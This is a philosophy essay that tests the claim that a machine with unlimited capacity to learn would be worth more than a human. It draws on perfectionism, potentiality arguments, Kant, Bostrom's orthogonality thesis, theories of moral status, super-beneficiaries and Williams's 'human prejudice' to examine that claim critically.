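Judith Jarvis Thomson (1999), in *Goodness and Advice*, added that things can be good in ways that do not depend on their kind. Something can be good for making cheesecake, hot lemonade can be good for a man with a sore throat, and a person can be good at chess or morally good. St Francis was good because he was just and kind, and chocolate is good because it tastes good. If goodness were a single property, one could ask whether St Francis or chocolate had more of it, and Thomson could make no sense of that question.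 She would presumably ask anyone who called the machine better than a brain in what way it was better. The machine might be better at mathematics and better for designing drugs, but worse for the people whose jobs it took.

A defender of the superiority argument could say, for example, that the machine would be a better person than a human. This is a proper comparison by Geach's standard, because "person" is a kind that covers both. But people usually judge whether someone is a good person by their honesty, fairness and kindness, and a capacity to learn doesn't guarantee any of these.

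Other philosophers think that some things are good without qualification. Cosker-Rowland (2015), in *In defence of good simpliciter*, gives the Nazis' defeat in the war as an example. Calling it good does not seem to mean only that it was good for a lot of people. People also argue about whether it is good to punish a wrongdoer when the punishment benefits nobody. If Geach and Thomson are right, one side of that argument is talking nonsense or has misunderstood its own claim, and Cosker-Rowland thinks we need a strong reason to accept this.

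That seems right, so a defender can at least coherently claim that the existence of a great mind would be good in itself. That claim still needs support, and it is weaker than the claim that such a mind would rank above a human one. Many people think it good in itself that Bach's cantatas exist, but all of them would save a librarian before saving the manuscripts.

### Developed abilities

Perfectionism is the best-known theory on which great abilities are good in themselves. *Perfectionism* (Hurka, 2021) describes it as the view that we should promote objective goods, which are good whether or not anyone enjoys or wants them. Historically, these have included knowledge, moral virtue, the appreciation of beauty and the achievement of difficult goals. Broad versions of the theory list the goods, while narrower ones, including Hurka's, derive them from human nature. *Consequentialist Perfectionism*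 (Haji, 2010) summarises Hurka's version as the view that developing the properties that make up human nature is good in itself, and that we should promote their greatest development in everyone.

If a good life is defined by a list of goods such as achievement, a capable machine could do very well. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, cite an account by Hurka and John Tasioulas in which the best achievements reach challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate smaller plans. A machine whose attention never drifted could carry out projects far more elaborate than any person's. It is less clear whether its life would be better overall. A mind that never tired of geometry, for example, would have little reason to make friends, and *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective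 Altruism Forum, points out that a good life may need a balance of different goods.

The narrower versions do not obviously apply to machines, which have no human nature to develop. *Prudential Perfectionism* starts from the idea that what is good for a creature is to flourish as the kind of creature it is. For example, playing and catching birds are good for a cat, while successful projects and valued relationships are good for its owner. The essay then replaces the category "human" with "valuer". A machine that valued things could also be a valuer, but learning faster would not necessarily make it more of one.

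Perfectionism also gives no credit for capacity alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), a person with extraordinary potential who reaches only a modest level has not achieved perfection, on the version of the theory based on human nature, because she was capable of so much more. A mind with an unlimited capacity to learn would always be in her position, because however much it learned, it would have developed only a negligible share of its capacity. Perfectionists can avoid this odd result by measuring how much a mind has developed instead of what share, but a machine would still get no credit for its capacity until it had learned something.

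Some perfectionists have ranked people by their abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "superman" version of perfectionism, associated with Nietzsche, that counts only the excellence of a few people such as Socrates or Goethe. A milder version counts everyone's development but gives extra weight to the greatest. If value rises with the square of a mind's development, and a machine is a thousand times as developed as a person, the machine's development is worth a million times as much as the person's. About 8,000 such machines would then match the value of the whole human population's development.

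Even that calculation measures only the value of what minds achieve. A university can give its most gifted student extra teaching without supposing that her life matters more than her classmates'. As Rawls observed, perfectionism is often just one part of a moral theory, and the other parts can include a duty to respect everyone equally.

### Potential kings

If premise 4 is true, the machine is superior whatever it has learned so far, so its worth would have to come from its potential. Philosophers have examined the step from potential to worth closely in the debate about abortion. Jason Eberl sets out a common argument that embryos and fetuses have the same very high moral value as persons, and therefore the same right to life, because they have the potential to develop into persons.

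Peter Singer replied that Prince Charles was a potential king but did not have the rights of a king. Charles gained those rights only when he became king in 2022. Joel Feinberg made the same point about Jimmy Carter, who was a potential president at six but had no claim to command the army. Someone who will qualify for a right later does not have it yet, and the same reasoning applies to a mind that could come to deserve admiration.

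Opponents of abortion can reply, as an article in the online journal Public Discourse explains, that having the potential is enough to make someone a person now. Their argument then does not have to turn a potential right into an actual one. This avoids Singer's objection, because a king's rights come with an office and a right to life may not. But it assumes that potential is enough, which the critics deny.

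A being's potential could also partly determine its moral status. The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that a baby's potential gives it a higher moral status than its present abilities alone would. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests that the potential to become a "supermind" could plausibly raise a being's status even more. This is probably the most promising argument that greater capacity would make a mind worthier.

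The answer depends on what counts as potential. Vallicella, in *Does the Potentiality Argument Prove Too Much?*, distinguishes real potential from the mere possibility of being transformed, since otherwise everything would be a potential person. Bostrom and Shulman imagine a technology that could turn a large boulder into a superintelligence, but this would not give every boulder the potential that matters. They think this potential depends partly on what would happen by default and on how small a change is needed. An AI that needs enormously more computing power to become superintelligent has less of it than one that needs only a little more. An AI that would be superintelligent if somebody removed a safety limit has more than either.

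An untrained neural network with unlimited capacity could learn everything, but it starts with random weights and will learn nothing until somebody supplies a training program, a great deal of data and electricity. A baby depends on other people too, but one that is fed and talked to will learn to speak without anyone designing its education. The network therefore needs more outside help than the baby does to realize its potential.

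A programmer can also create a thousand untrained networks in a moment by starting from different random numbers. If each had a higher moral standing than a person because of its potential, deleting them all would be worse than killing a thousand people. A defender of this view could say that the learner is the network together with its data and a training program that is already running. That is more plausible, but such a system has begun to learn, so its standing might come from what it has become rather than from its potential.

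An untrained machine can still be worth keeping for its value to others, just as seed corn is worth keeping for its value to the farmer.

### Talent and goodwill

Immanuel Kant began the first section of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) by claiming that nothing is good without qualification except a good will. Understanding, wit and judgement are desirable in many ways, but they can be extremely harmful if the will that uses them is bad. A villain's coolness makes him more dangerous and, Kant thought, more detestable. Kant's claim conflicts with Geach's later view that nothing is good without qualification, but on both views cleverness is good only with qualification.

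A greater capacity to learn makes a mind better at achieving its aims, whether they are good or bad. Learning chemistry faster would make a poisoner more dangerous, but it wouldn't make him a better person. Ignorance also does harm. Well-meaning doctors killed many patients before they learned to wash their hands, so someone who wants to do good has a strong reason to become more capable.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An extremely intelligent machine could have the final goal of making as many paper clips as possible, and learning more about the world would help it make more. Bostrom's claim is about what is possible, so intelligence and good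 goals might still often go together in practice, for example because developers train their most capable systems to be considerate. But if he is right, a mind's capacity to learn does not guarantee that its goals are good.

Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, can argue that these truths are something to learn, so a better learner should be better at learning them. Chalmers raised a similar possibility in his 2010 paper on the singularity. On a Kantian view, a more rational mind would also be more moral, but David Hume held that reason alone does not determine what to value.

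One difficulty for the realists is evidence. A machine that read every book would learn what people have believed about right and wrong. If nearly all the books defended slavery, it would need another way to discover that they were mistaken. More capacity might not help, just as Gold's language learner could not identify a language without information that the speaker never supplied.

Realists can answer that people have corrected many moral mistakes by noticing that their beliefs conflict, and that a tireless learner would notice more conflicts. They also deny that all consistent goals are equally reasonable. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. He makes no mistake about the facts, yet Parfit thought his preference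 was irrational. If Parfit was right, there are some goals that a perfectly rational mind could not have.

People can also know what is right and not do it. A con artist may know that it is wrong to rob a pensioner and do it anyway. Some philosophers think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motive not to do it, but the motive may be weak. Bostrom adds that a machine could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack whatever faculty lets a mind recognise moral truths or be moved by them. The realists' reply works only if unlimited learning includes moral insight and that insight controls what the mind does. Defining "unlimited" to include both makes premise 1 much harder to defend.

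Designers might make a good machine more directly. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a digital mind that starts with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motivation to do right, so that it never does wrong, whereas every adult human has done wrong. It would be fair to call that mind morally better than people, but a slower machine with the same motivation would have an equally good will.

### Who counts, and how much

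Moral status is separate from moral goodness. A murderer has interests that matter for his own sake, and a perfectly behaved thermostat has none.

On one view, a being's moral status depends on whether it is sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. This is Singer's reason for giving equal consideration to the interests of humans and other animals. The online profile *Peter Singer* quotes his definition of speciesism as a bias in favour of one's own species and against others. On this view, a mouse has moral status even though it will never learn much, while a machine that has mastered every subject has none if it feels nothing.

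*Why digital minds could be a big deal*, an essay on the moral status of AI, puts the chance that an AI could have moral status at about 70%. One reason it gives is that human experience seems to depend more on what the brain does than on its biological details, which vary a good deal without much effect on experience. The essay also questions whether pleasure and pain are necessary for moral status. A person with an extreme inability to feel pleasure would still matter, so having any experiences may be enough for a being with sophisticated abilities.

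Some philosophers think that a being without experiences could also matter morally, because knowledge or satisfied desires could be good for it. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that some language agents, which add memory and planning to a language model, may already have wellbeing for similar reasons. This view comes about as close as any account of moral status to counting learning in a mind's favor, because a mind that knew more would have more of something good for it. The essay on digital minds gives some weight to the idea that a being without experiences could matter, but doubts it. Philosophers developed these theories with conscious beings in mind, so they may have assumed that only a conscious being can benefit from knowledge.

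Uncertainty about who has moral status is a reason for care. If nobody can tell whether a patient in a coma can still suffer, doctors should not give the patient a drug that would cause agony in someone who can. Jeff Sebo argues more generally in *The Moral Circle* (2025) that we should give some consideration to any being with a realistic chance of mattering morally. This is a reason to give machines some moral consideration, but it does not justify ranking them above people.

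In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed that people are equal because they all meet a minimum standard, the capacity for moral personality. This means being able to have a view of one's own good and a sense of justice. He called this capacity a range property and compared it to being inside a circle, where points near the edge are just as much inside as points near the centre. A machine that met the standard would be people's equal, however much more it could learn.

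Critics ask why an ability should matter so much up to the threshold and not at all beyond it. A Rawlsian can answer that the threshold marks what someone needs to give and receive justice. Similarly, a driver has to see well enough to read a number plate, but exceptional eyesight does not give them the right to drive faster. Allen Buchanan, who defended a threshold in 2009, added that it is hard to say what a higher status would be.

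Kagan thinks moral status comes in degrees, and that the weight of an interest depends on how strong it is and on the status of the being that has it. If a person has a status of 1 and a superior being has a status of 5, curing the superior being's headache matters as much as curing equally bad headaches in five people. Kagan bases status on psychological abilities and potentials, and since a machine could have more of these than a person, he accepts that there could be beings above us. Of these theories, his is the most favourable to the idea that a more capable mind would be worthier, but capacity to learn would be at most one of the abilities that count.

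Shulman and Bostrom adopt the principle that if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. An objection in the forum post on their paper is that this should not be called a ban on discrimination by material, since someone who thinks that only biological neurons can be conscious could accept the principle and still deny machines any moral status.

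### Minds that could outweigh us

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, beings that gain far more happiness from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, seem to have to sacrifice everyone to the monsters. Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that machines could make it a practical problem. They replace "monster" with two more neutral terms. A super-beneficiary turns resources into wellbeing more efficiently than any human can, and a super-patient has a higher moral status than a human.

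Suppose one unit of electricity gives a person 10 units of wellbeing, and a person's moral status is 1. A super-beneficiary might get 1,000 units of wellbeing from the same electricity and have the same status as a person. A super-patient might get only 10 units but have a status of 100. Multiplying wellbeing by status would give each of them a claim of 1,000, compared with the person's 10. The super-patient's stronger claim depends on Kagan's controversial idea that status can rise above the human level, while the super-beneficiary's requires only equal status.

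Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more wellbeing from resources, and hardly any of them involve learning. A digital mind could be cheaper to keep alive, or run so fast that it experienced a thousand years in one. It could also feel stronger pleasures. Evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of breeding again, while no single meal is worth nearly as much. Engineers would not have to copy that imbalance. And if wellbeing means getting what one wants, a machine that wanted only for there to be at least fourteen stars would be satisfied for a very long time without learning anything.

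So a super-beneficiary could have little intelligence. If a mind's claim on the world's resources depends on its wellbeing, a very happy machine that learned nothing could have a stronger claim than a deeply unhappy genius.

One of the nine ways, according to the forum post, is fast reproduction, which would make digital minds numerous but would not make any single one more efficient. According to the post, it is also unclear whether pleasures in different minds can differ in their maximum intensity, since nobody has a good way to compare them. Someone who thinks they can might start with two identical brains, make one less sensitive to pain and compare the two. But that comparison would be much harder with a brain and a machine that produced their feelings in completely different ways.

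If super-beneficiaries existed, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful. Other moral theories allow people to keep what they own, but Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary principles of fairness would still cause trouble. If digital minds had the same right to a basic income as people, and could multiply quickly, an equal payment would soon fall below what a person needs to live. The forum post's sensible answer to part of this problem is that a government could pay humans more than machines because humans need more. Many countries already pay disabled people extra for the same reason, and few people consider that unfair to everybody else.

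Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the human share would still be a hundred times today's whole economy. Utilitarians would lose almost nothing, and people might get most of what they wanted. This may be a wise bargain, but it would not settle whether people deserved their share or were only lucky enough to negotiate it.

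### Taking the human side

Bernard Williams argued that people don't need a neutral justification for caring especially about human beings. His 2006 essay "The Human Prejudice" argues that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are more or less important than other creatures. Things matter to someone, and human beings matter to us. Williams imagined wise, well-meaning aliens who come to govern the Earth and conclude that it would be better without us. He thought the question would then be which side we are on, and that a human who sided with the aliens because they were wiser would have misunderstood something.

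If Williams is right, even a flawless argument that the machine is worth more would not oblige people to give way to it. He also undermines any claim that humans are worth more from a neutral point of view, because he thinks no neutral ranking exists.

The usual objection is that racists have also asked whose side people are on. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar loyalties to justify oppressing many human groups and abusing animals. Williams thought the two cases differ because people openly act on the reason "he is a human being" all the time, while racists have usually felt a need to invent other reasons. This is true of many racists, but some have openly given race as their reason.

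People could instead favour those who belong to their community. But as Shulman and Bostrom point out, that would not reliably put humans first. A machine that had worked for years as someone's assistant might be closer to that person than a stranger on the other side of the world.

### Quick and slow learners

Capacity to learn does not seem to determine worth. If it did, a child who learns to read in six months would be worth more than one who takes three years, and a firefighter who could save only one of them should choose the faster learner. Young children would be worth more than their grandparents, who learn new languages less well. Henry Molaison would have lost much of his worth in 1953, when brain surgery left him almost unable to form new lasting memories of facts or events, though he lived for another 55 years and liked doing crosswords.

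A defender could reply that premise 4 compares only unlimited minds with limited ones, so it does not rank any human above another, since all humans are limited. But it is hard to see why unlimited capacity should bring greater worth if a larger finite capacity does not. The reply also fails if "unlimited" means "vastly greater", as it must for any machine that people could build, because the machine then has more of something that people also have in different amounts.

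Slow learners are better protected if everyone above a threshold of psychological capacity deserves equal respect. Jeff McMahan defended this view in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), arguing that killing one person is as wrong as killing another, whatever their intelligence or age. Below the threshold, he argued, the wrongness of killing depends on the strength of the being's interest in continuing to live. But some people with very severe cognitive disabilities fall below it. McMahan accepted that their status is close to that of animals with similar abilities, and concluded that we should treat those animals much better and revise some of our beliefs about those people.

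The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay, whose daughter Sesha has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects this approach. In her 2005 essay "At the Margins of Moral Personhood", she argued that no list of psychological abilities determines who is a person. Sesha is capable of love and of enjoying music, and she belongs to a family and to human society. Kittay thinks such relationships are part of what makes someone matter morally.

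McMahan answers that relationships give special duties to the people in them. Bostrom and Shulman cite him for the point that a parent has two reasons not to harm a child: the child's moral status and the parent's particular obligation. A stranger has only the first. Kittay can reply that everyone is some mother's child, so a stranger who harms Sesha also wrongs the people who care for her, and treats one such child as less than another. This explains why all of society has a duty to disabled people. Its implications for someone nobody has ever loved are less clear. The argument might also apply to machines, since Bostrom and Shulman note that simple AIs could gain status from relationships with more advanced ones that care about them.

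Kagan has to explain how moral status can come in degrees without differing from one person to another. He thinks a severely disabled person whose abilities are like an animal's has a raised status because she could easily have had ordinary human abilities, while the animal could not. Many people will find it strange that someone's status should depend on abilities she will never have.

He can say that ordinary differences between people are small compared with the differences between people and other animals, and that a workable morality should ignore them. This is like rounding to the nearest hundred, so that people with scores of 80 and 120 both count as 100. But a person with a score of 40 would count as 0, so rounding also leaves out some of those who most need protection, unless what they might have been makes up the difference. A machine with a score of a million would still count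 as a million, far above any person.

Status might instead level off as ability grows. Suppose that a mind with capacity *c* has a status of

c / (c + 1)

A slow learner with a capacity of 50 has a status of about 0.98, a quick learner with a capacity of 100 has about 0.99, and a machine with a capacity of a million has just under 1. The two people are now nearly equal in status, but the machine is only about as far above the quick learner as the quick learner is above the slow one.

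People can have equal moral status, and the machine a far higher one, only if status rises with mental capacity up to the human range, stays flat across it and then rises again. Kagan's rounding produces this pattern if the steps fall in the right places. But Shulman and Bostrom are suspicious of any theory that happens to put a special point on the scale of minds at the human level, and a flat stretch exactly as wide as the differences among human beings is suspicious for the same reason.
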